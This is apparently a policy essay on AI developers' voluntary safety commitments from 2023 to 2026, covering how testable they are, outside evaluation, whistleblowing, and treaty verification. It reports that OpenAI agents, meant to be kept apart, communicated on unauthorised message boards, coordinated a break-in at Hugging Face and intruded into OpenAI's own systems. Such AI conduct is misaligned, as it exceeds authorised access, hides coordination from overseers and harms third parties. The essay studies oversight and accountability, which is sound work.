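Competition law restricts agreements between rivals, but developers that fear an antitrust suit can still publish separate commitments about their own conduct and watch whether the others keep theirs. These commitments build trust only if outsiders can tell whether a company has kept them, which depends largely on the wording.

### The parts of a testable commitment

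To test a commitment, an outsider needs to know who has to act, what they must do, at what threshold, by what date, who judges the result, and what happens after a breach. Companies usually name themselves and describe an activity, but they tend to leave out the threshold, the date and the penalty, which are the parts most likely to cost them money.

In November 2026 several developers signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration agreed at a meeting in Paris. According to the text in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), they promised "fail-safe mechanisms" for stopping the models they control, even those still in training or used only inside the company. A company could say it had kept this promise if one engineer were able to switch off one model in an afternoon. A testable version might read:

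> From 1 March 2027, Company X and its subsidiaries will be able to stop every running copy of any model they are training or using internally, in owned or rented data centres, within ten minutes of an order from either of two named officers. Twice a year an outside evaluator, whose name Company X publishes, will order a stop without warning, time it, and publish the result within 14 days. If the stop takes longer than ten minutes, Company X will not start any new training run until it passes a second test.

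The numbers are illustrative. An AI agent can do a lot of damage in ten minutes, so the actual time limit should depend on how quickly the company's own agents have caused trouble in tests. "Any model" would cover thousands of small experiments, so the company could restrict the promise to models more capable than the best one it was selling a year earlier. A threshold based on computing power would be easier to measure, but it would go out of date as better methods produced more capable models with the same computing power.

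The judge is harder to get right, because an evaluator that the company pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. The promise therefore requires the company to publish the evaluator's name and the evaluator to publish the result. The company can impose the penalty on itself without waiting for a court. The penalty would be expensive, and a company might refuse it unless its rivals made similar promises.

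Precise wording also exposes companies to legal risk, which is probably one reason they like words such as "robust". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, and it is much easier to prove that a shutdown took 40 minutes than that a company's controls were not robust.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised to test models before release, share information about dangers, protect their model weights, and encourage outsiders to report faults. They also promised to help users recognise AI-generated content, report what their models could and could not do, study the risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies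 intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same subjects took effect.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that the first version of the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company in third place could therefore release a model much better than its last one without the commitments applying, as long as the market leader's model was better still. In September 2023, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. Changing that one phrase extended the threshold to cover such releases by companies behind the leader.

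The 2025 study turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was about 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

These scores measure disclosure, so a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero for security. Companies have a fair reason not to describe their security in detail, since attackers could use the information, but they could publish an outside auditor's verdict without those details. The zeros mean that the public had no way to check the promise, which is a problem in itself. A high score doesn't prove safe practice either, since OpenAI scored highest and its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

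Google and other companies had promised to publish a report on every significant new model they released to the public. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, and within days anybody could use it, but the first report did not appear until mid-April. Google explained the delay by saying the release had been "experimental". Sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking its word. Google could dispute this because nobody had defined a public release or set a deadline for the report.

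### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Companies made a more specific promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first, and four joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In it, the company had to set thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If it could not do so, it would not develop or release the model.

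The Seoul commitments were easy to check because each company had to publish a framework by a set date. About a dozen of the 20 companies met the deadline in some form. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks. Magic and Naver published theirs in the summer of 2024, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 did so in the days around the Paris summit. Mistral and Zhipu AI were among those that published nothing in time.

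xAI published a draft that applied only to future models it had not yet begun to develop. It promised a proper version within three months, missed that deadline as well, and published one in August 2025. Outsiders could see each of these failures without any special access to the company.

They could do much less about the contents, because each company chose its own thresholds, judged its own models and could rewrite the framework afterwards. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities its framework tracked. It also said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable ones. The following month, Anthropic narrowed its stricter security standard so that the company no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the weights. About a week later, it released the first model to which that standard applied.

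Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would help nobody if less careful rivals carried on. Instead, it promised regular public reports on risk, which outsiders may find more useful than a promised pause that never happens. Still, the original promise was meant for situations in which keeping it would be expensive, and the company withdrew it as such a situation came closer.

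### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of controls and audits. Companies must monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an outside auditor or evaluator must each check that these controls work. An independent board committee must receive all the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems.

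It is clear which companies signed, though Microsoft and Amazon are missing. Some of the signatories' obligations are also clear, because an outsider can find out whether a company has hired an auditor and set up a board committee. The clause on hacking is stricter than it looks, because under its plain wording another break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be a breach. A company could reply that it had promised only controls, and that controls sometimes fail.

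The rest of the Accord is much weaker. It applies to "frontier models" without defining them, and it sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. It also sets no deadline for appointing the auditor or repairing a fault. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that it names no auditors. Each company can pick its own, and the auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended". The auditor can therefore truthfully approve controls that were intended to do very little. Auditors who certify chemical companies under Responsible Care work within much the same limit.

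The Accord also doesn't require anyone to publish the audits. The signatories expect the four layers to give the public confidence, but the reports go to the board. Publishing a summary would have taken little effort, and the companies could have left technical secrets out of it.

The agreement has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports that Trump defended self-policing by saying that the models are very complex and hard for outsiders to "get into". The difficulty is real, but it is an odd argument for an agreement that relies on outside auditors. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse,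 but not the FTC, which is the agency most able to act on a broken promise to customers.

The companies also gave up little by signing the accord. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices, and that leading labs' internal controls did not always work. The startup AIUC had published a standard for AI safety audits the year before, with input from several AI companies. The signatories could have adopted that standard or named another, so that six auditors would at least ask the same questions.

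### The Paris Call

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. It also lists four civil-society organisations, including LawZero, the safety organisation of the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

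Even the list of signatories is uncertain. The Dutch government's version, dated the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI and all the civil-society groups. The declaration stayed open for endorsements, which explains the new countries but not the missing company. The texts also differ, so an auditor would first have to find out which one a company had signed. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both include "verification" among the areas where the signatories want immediate results, but the Canadian version does not.

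The Paris Call covers more than the Accord. Besides the shutdown mechanisms, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. The signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to set up a public repository for them. They also agree to share information on incidents, and governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The text explicitly includes the risk of losing control of a model. It also covers internal use, which improves on promises that apply only from public release, since a model can do harm before the company sells it.

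But many of these promises come with qualifications that negate them. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company can probably comply without changing anything. On other subjects, such as people removing the safeguards from openly released models, developers merely "acknowledge" the risk.

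The signatories also commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that competent national authorities have set or recognised. This commitment could have some effect in the European Union, because the AI Act gives authorities standards to apply. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the United States did not sign. If no American authority sets or recognises a standard, it is unclear what these companies have agreed to comply with at home.

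CeSIA, a French AI-safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. Its main gap, also highlighted in Stanciuc's article, is that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. They promised common methods for evaluating models but did not agree what result would be too dangerous. Two developers could run the same test on whether a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon, get the same alarming score, and make opposite decisions about release without either breaking its promises. CeSIA had helped to launch an appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, but the Paris Call contains none.

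The table below scores both agreements on the six parts. A part gets two points if an outsider could use it to test a company, one if it is incomplete, and none if it is missing.

| Part | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | 2: six named companies | 1: published lists differ |
| What they must do | 1: auditor and board committee are clear, "robust" controls are not | 1: wide promises with many qualifications |
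| Threshold | 0: no limit on risk | 0: no limit on risk |
| Date | 0: no deadline | 0: no deadline |
| Who judges | 1: an auditor the company picks, reporting to its board | 1: outside evaluators "as appropriate", and national authorities |
| What follows a breach | 0: nothing stated | 0: nothing stated |
| Total out of 12 | 4 | 3 |

The one-point difference means little, and somebody who values breadth could reasonably prefer the Paris Call. Adding up the parts also overrates both agreements, since a promise that describes the duty perfectly but has no threshold or deadline is still very hard to break. Both agreements are a step backwards from Seoul on dates, because the frameworks promised there had a known due date.

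### Starting vague and tightening later

After the White House meeting, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta gave the usual defence of such texts, calling the Accord "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Amodei also told reporters that it was only a start, according to Basu. On this view, only the most willing companies would have signed if the Accord had demanded a threshold and a penalty from the first day, and once a company has signed something, others can press it to sign something better.

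The Accord did bring in companies that usually stay away. Meta had refused to sign the European Union's much more detailed code of practice, and xAI had signed only one of its chapters. But neither company signed the Paris Call, nor did Google, although it is about as vague as the Accord, so vague wording can't fully explain which companies signed. A better guess seems to be the US government's position, since the president attended the Accord's signing and his government declined to join the Paris Call.

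Company commitments have not always become stricter over time. The White House closed the gap in its threshold within two months, and the Seoul commitments added a deadline and a promise not to release models that companies could not make safe. Both improvements came when a government called the companies together for another round. When OpenAI and Anthropic revised their frameworks on their own, they loosened important parts. The two agreements of 2026 also came from new rounds but had no deadlines, so another round does not guarantee a better text. Some earlier promises became stricter when legislators turned them into law, but the companies' signatures did not oblige legislators to do so.

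Tightening commitments can also take too long. Responsible Care ran for more than a decade before it required outside certification, and a frontier AI developer could train many generations of models in that time.

A vague promise may also make officials less likely to demand a threshold next year, because those who regard the problem as solved have little reason to do so. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap in place of federal legislation, which Trump opposes. Basu reports that David Sacks, by then advising Trump on AI, welcomed it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

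A better argument for some vagueness is that nobody can list every danger in advance. A company that promised only to pass a named test for biological weapons could keep its word while its agents took over somebody's servers. So a commitment should probably keep a broad duty to prevent serious harm and add a few specific minimum requirements. The outside evaluator can test those requirements now, and critics can cite the broad duty when an unexpected danger appears.

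If organisers need a loose text to get reluctant companies to sign, they can include a date after which its terms become stricter. For example, signatories might have until 30 June 2027 to publish their thresholds, after which any company that hadn't would have to use the evaluator's. A company that disliked this could leave, but only publicly and on a known date.

The Accord's signatories have already agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and they could use those meetings to add the missing parts. They could agree fairly safely on how auditors should test a model and when to publish the results. Agreeing on a limit that delays releases would bring back the antitrust risk, so each company would do better to adopt its limit separately or take it from an outside body.

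## Checking compliance from outside government

No public inspector checks most of the promises in the White House Accord and the Paris Call, so campaigners, employees, raters and outside evaluators have to do it. Their findings depend heavily on who can deny them access.

### Campaigners who monitor a treaty

The 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines has no permanent inspection body, and governments report on themselves once a year. In June 1998 the coalition of NGOs that had pushed for the treaty set up Landmine Monitor to report on governments independently.

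More than a dozen researchers covered over 30 countries for the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), with help from local campaigners. They relied mainly on public information and on what governments, NGOs and people in the field told them. Editors used this material to update each country's profile and write a global overview. A committee of five NGOs reviewed the text with the lead editors and the coalition's staff. Governments can send corrections after publication. According to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020.

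Governments use such reports to start a conversation with the accused state. In January 2023 Human Rights Watch, one of the coalition's founders, reported that Ukrainian forces had apparently fired rockets carrying thousands of mines in and around the city of Izium. The Committee on Cooperative Compliance, made up of five member states, considers whether such allegations are credible. It wrote to Ukraine the next month, according to its *Preliminary Observations* (2025). Ukraine replied that it had no information confirming the report, and in 2024 it said its security service was conducting a criminal investigation. Three years after the first letter, the other member states still had no results from the investigation, according to Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Compliance to the Mine Ban Treaty Intersessional Meeting* (2026). By then, social media posts by Ukrainian units and other public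 sources suggested that people in Ukraine were making new mines and that Ukrainian forces were using them.

Other accused governments have gone slightly further. Yemen admitted in 2013 that its Republican Guard had laid mines two years earlier, and sent the case to a military tribunal, which then halted. Sudan set up an investigation board, made up mainly of NGOs, under its national mine-action centre. The board cleared the army in the places it visited but could not reach three others. The treaty also allows formal fact-finding missions, but member states prefer informal consultation, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Fulfil Other Treaty Obligations*. So campaigners can usually get a government to respond to an accusation, but governments only occasionally admit a violation.

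Landmine Monitor doesn't send researchers into danger, so it has the least information about places where armies are fighting, which is also where they are most likely to lay mines. Armies can also close roads to researchers. Donors have some influence too. Nine governments and the Holy See helped to fund the 2025 edition, and the United States, which has not joined the treaty, limited its grant to subjects such as casualties and clearance, excluding research on who uses, makes or stockpiles mines. With so many donors, though, no single donor could easily close the project.

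AI campaigners have less evidence to work with than landmine campaigners, who can point to craters and victims. A training run mainly leaves a record of electricity use. Researchers can follow the construction of large data centres through satellite images and planning permits, but they can't tell from a satellite image whether a company has paused the training run inside.

### Employees who report violations

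People who work at a weapons facility can report violations that inspectors miss. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic-bomb project in 1944 and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995, doubted that inspectors alone could guarantee a world without nuclear weapons, since a government might hide a few. In the early 1990s he proposed adding "societal verification", or verification by citizens. A treaty would require every country to pass a law giving its citizens the right and duty to report violations to an international authority, and protecting those who did. Scientists and engineers mattered most to the scheme because no government can build a bomb without them.

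Whether someone reports a violation depends on how many people know about it. Suppose 500 people know, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 1 − 0.995^500, or about 92 per cent. If only 20 people know, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. In the racing game, the fine must exceed 1 divided by the probability that a racing company pays it. If every report leads to a fine, the fine must therefore exceed about 1.1 when 500 people know and about 10.5 when 20 people know.

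However, people rarely decide independently whether to report a violation. From the 1970s the Soviet Union ran a secret biological-weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, in breach of a treaty it had helped to write. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Because the staff all feared the same police, employing more people did little to raise the chance that someone would report the programme.

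AI employees who consider speaking out mostly fear losing their jobs and shares. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists published them. The law now protects some AI whistleblowers, though the main protections differ considerably.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report |
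|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself |
| EU whistleblower rules, covering the AI Act since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Senate in May 2025 | Employees and contractors | Breaches of federal law, and serious AI dangers even where no law forbids them |

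Under SB 53, an employee can report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority or somebody inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, but the law's special protection leaves out contractors and ordinary engineers who come across a hidden training run. European law covers more people, and lets them go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger is imminent. But it protects reports about breaches of the AI Act, and a company can do something very dangerous without breaching the Act. The Senate bill would fill both gaps and stop companies from using employment contracts to waive the protection.

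None of these laws helps an employee who doesn't know what is happening. A company can split a project among small teams so that few people understand the whole, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research. Rotblat could assume that a bomb needed hundreds of scientists, but a future training run might need only a dozen. The AI agents doing the rest of the work wouldn't lose shares by reporting a problem, but they have no legal right to do so.

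Former employees can still warn in general terms. ABC News reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire public warning shortly before the industry's leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Such a warning can change the public debate without revealing secrets. To prove that a company broke a particular promise, the researcher would usually have to disclose documents, which carries a much greater legal risk.

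### The AI Safety Index

Raters work entirely from outside, so companies find it harder to stop them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and existential safety. The institute's staff gathered public documents and test results up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies on matters they rarely publish, such as whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts then graded each company from A to F in each area. The published scores are averages of these grades, with a C worth 2 and a B worth 3.

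| Company | Overall grade | Score | Grade in December 2025 | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | F |
| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | D− | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated | F |

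The detailed findings are more useful than the letter grades because a campaigner or investor can ask a company to fix a specific problem and check the next year whether it did. For example, OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has no procedure linking a breach of its safety thresholds to a decision about release.

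The letter grades are harder to interpret because each expert could weigh the indicators differently and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders can't tell whether the panel agreed that OpenAI deserved a C or split between a B and a D.

Companies have objected to earlier editions. Google DeepMind responded to the July 2025 Index by saying that its safety work "extends well beyond what's been captured". This is probably true, since the Index mostly measures disclosure, as the scoring of the White House commitments did. But a company can disclose more by answering the Index's survey. xAI answered Reuters' questions about the December 2025 edition with "Legacy media lies", apparently an automatic reply.

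A fairer objection, though more to the rater than to the ratings, is that the institute also campaigns for AI regulation. It launched a multimillion-dollar campaign in early 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Some of its panellists lead advocacy groups or have long warned about extinction. A panel of AI optimists might have given higher marks for existential safety, though it would probably still have ranked Anthropic above xAI.

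Grades also leave out anything a company has not disclosed or has yet to notice. OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training in May 2026, weeks before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the public did not hear about it until August, after the break-in at Hugging Face.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei offered outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and Altman promised to match the offer. It was meant to let outsiders see such problems earlier. Evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, much as nuclear operators let each other's engineers into the control room.

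Anthropic moved first, announcing a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on 18 September. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet settled what embedded evaluators should see, how they should report or who should fund them.

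Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can remove sensitive information from the text.

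That exception turned out to be large. In November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a reasonable concern, particularly for a company that says it wants to slow the race. Without that evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's but not the same as seeing the evidence. METR was at least allowed to say that evidence was missing and to describe it in general terms.

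OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) approves of the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI gives the evaluators some of the resources its researchers use, depending on the task. It presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention the pledge.

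Each evaluator has a limited task. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company control over the kind of report that Rotblat wanted people to make without permission.

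### What METR could see after the Hugging Face incident

METR's investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how such terms work in practice. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated with each other, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

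OpenAI set the scope of the investigation. The investigators could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July and answer seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their misbehaviour. The agreement excluded earlier incidents in training, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of its safeguards and its plans for repair. These exclusions covered most of what an outsider would need to judge whether OpenAI had been careless.

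METR had earlier listed what an independent investigator needs (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). The table compares that list with what OpenAI provided.

| What METR says an investigator needs | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | The public model, but not the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents, which OpenAI had shut down |
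| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 full transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreement |

The transcripts were the most valuable part. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of that sample, OpenAI invited the team back and supplied a second set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. METR tested whether the records were complete by picking 100 of the agents' messages at random and trying to find the transcript each came from. It concluded that its records covered a little over 90 per cent of the relevant activity. Other evaluators could copy this check, which makes it harder for a company to hand over only the records that suit it.

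The investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack. METR found no sign that Sol's analysis was deliberately misleading, but could not rule this out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the broad terms of their agreement, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR reported that, except where the text marked a gap, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and asked for the access and editorial independence that the National Transportation Safety Board has. That agency investigates American air crashes and can legally demand records and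 testimony, and the airline doesn't edit its report.

### Who pays, who publishes and who may return

METR took no fee from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. Accenture's position is more awkward because it advises businesses on adopting AI, and in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 staff to use Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic's own test of independence excludes evaluators that hold shares in the company they evaluate. Accenture may do excellent work, but a damning report on Claude would make one of its services harder to sell.

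An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid matters a great deal. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe assigning auditors at random to about half of 473 plants. These auditors earned a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that their readings might be rechecked. They were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most.

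Anthropic has proposed something similar for AI. Its proposed legislation would require large developers to hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them, and a rating and assignment system would stop them from shopping for a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. But few organisations can do the work. METR is already evaluating both Anthropic and OpenAI, and an assignment system changes little if it keeps choosing from the same two or three evaluators.

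Evaluators want to be invited back, and that incentive is harder to remove than a fee. METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that it worried about discouraging them from bringing in investigators after future incidents. These concerns affected its decisions during drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. An evaluator would have less reason to worry if it had a multi-year contract that the company could not end over an unwelcome finding, or a legal right of entry.

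### Checking an agreement between countries

An international agreement would make all these problems worse, because each government would suspect the other's evaluators of spying. Recent proposals therefore combine people with machines that reveal as little as possible. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that AI chips occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show that the snapshots came from a permitted training run.

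The sample can be small. If a banned run used 3 per cent of a country's declared chips, and each of those held a telltale snapshot, a random inspection of 100 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.97^100) of finding at least one of them. That chance is practically the same whether the country declared 100,000 chips or ten million. Sampling can't find chips that the country never declared, but a satellite, a customs record or an employee might reveal them.

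*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, sets out six largely independent layers of checks, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six. One layer uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. The layers that rely on people are the closest to being usable, because engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment for the others.

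Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of advanced chips. Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, propose a much lower threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of clusters of more than about 16 top-end chips, and it also protects whistleblowers. A threshold that low would cover many universities and small firms, which would make it much harder to win support for the agreement and to enforce it. A threshold in the thousands is more practical today, but inspectors would have to keep lowering it as training became more efficient.

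How well anyone can check compliance also depends on what the countries agree to limit. Amodei thinks a ban on narrow uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, followed by shared testing before release. A speed limit on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. Counting chips would only partly check compliance with a speed limit, because a laboratory can speed up by finding better methods on the same hardware. Someone would have to go inside the laboratory and judge how fast the research was moving. METR tried this at Anthropic in October 2026, and even with the company's cooperation, researchers on both sides were very unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

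## Building a public movement that can bargain

Evaluators and whistleblowers can show that a company has broken a promise, but the company can ignore them if doing so has no consequences. A social movement can impose consequences. Public concern alone is not enough, since millions of people can worry about AI without any company or minister having to respond.

### What a movement can trade

A movement that wants to bargain needs a specific demand, a target with the power to grant it, and a way to penalize the target for refusing. It usually needs a coalition too, because few groups can exert much pressure alone. It must also be able to call off the pressure once it gets what it asked for.

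Suppose granting a movement's demand would cost the target C, and the movement can do damage worth D. The target expects that damage with probability p if it refuses and r if it agrees, so it gains by agreeing when (p − r)D is greater than C. For example, suppose a company would lose $100 million if residents delayed its data centre by a year. It puts the chance of a delay at 60 per cent if it refuses to pay for its own power lines and 10 per cent if it agrees. The company then gains by agreeing if the lines cost less than $50 million. If the residents will fight the building whatever the company does, p and r are equal, and the company has no reason to offer them anything.

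In the racing game, pressure works like a fine. If campaigners lower every company's payoff from racing by d, restraint becomes the better choice once d plus the expected fine, qF, exceeds 1. But campaigners rarely hurt every company equally, because a company that cares about its reputation has more to lose than one that ignores its critics. A campaign against a single developer may therefore slow only the more careful company.

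*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the case of Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025 over the race to build human-level AI. Michael Trazzi, who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London the same month, asked its head, Demis Hassabis, to promise to stop if the other companies did. Trazzi's demand was easier to grant because a conditional promise requires little of a company while its rivals are still racing. By making one, the company also tells its rivals that they would not be stopping alone.

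### Evidence from rallies and petitions

Protests tend to be largest where people already agree with them, which makes it hard to tell whether a protest changed anything. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) used rainfall to address this problem. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people joined rallies of the Tea Party, a new conservative movement against government spending. The researchers compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been about as likely to get rain but stayed dry.

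Rain roughly halved attendance at the Tea Party rallies. Compared with rainy counties, dry counties later had about 13 per cent more local organisers, gave about 15 per cent more to a Tea Party campaign fund, and held rallies about twice as large the following year. An extra 0.1 per cent of the population protesting raised the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 congressional elections by 1.9 percentage points. On those figures, dry weather on the day of the rallies raised the Republican share by about 1.5 points. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large rallies in their districts.

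The method assumes that rain on that day affected later politics only through the rallies. Madestam and colleagues tested this by repeating the analysis with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced a combined effect as large. The effect on members of Congress did not fade over time. If rallies had only informed politicians of what voters already thought, the effect should have shrunk as other information arrived. It seems more likely that people met at the rallies, formed local groups and kept recruiting their neighbours.

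Opinion polls are a poor guide to how many people will do even a little of this work. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 about AI and automation, mainly their effects on jobs. Among those who had read no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. Almost 43 per cent of the whole sample said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 per cent signed when the survey gave them a link.

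The researchers also showed some participants a short political speech. A pessimistic speech raised the demand for intervention by 6.7 percentage points, while an optimistic or balanced one made people about three points less willing to sign. The experiment can't show whether fear of extinction would move more people than fear for their jobs, or fewer because it feels remote. It also took place well before the AI incidents of 2026.

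### Whether disruption helps

Campaigners disagree about whether a movement's radical flank, the part that uses more extreme tactics, helps or harms the rest of the movement. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this in two online experiments with 2,772 people (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). In the first, participants read about an animal-rights group that either held peaceful marches or blocked traffic and threw blood over meat lorries. All participants then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

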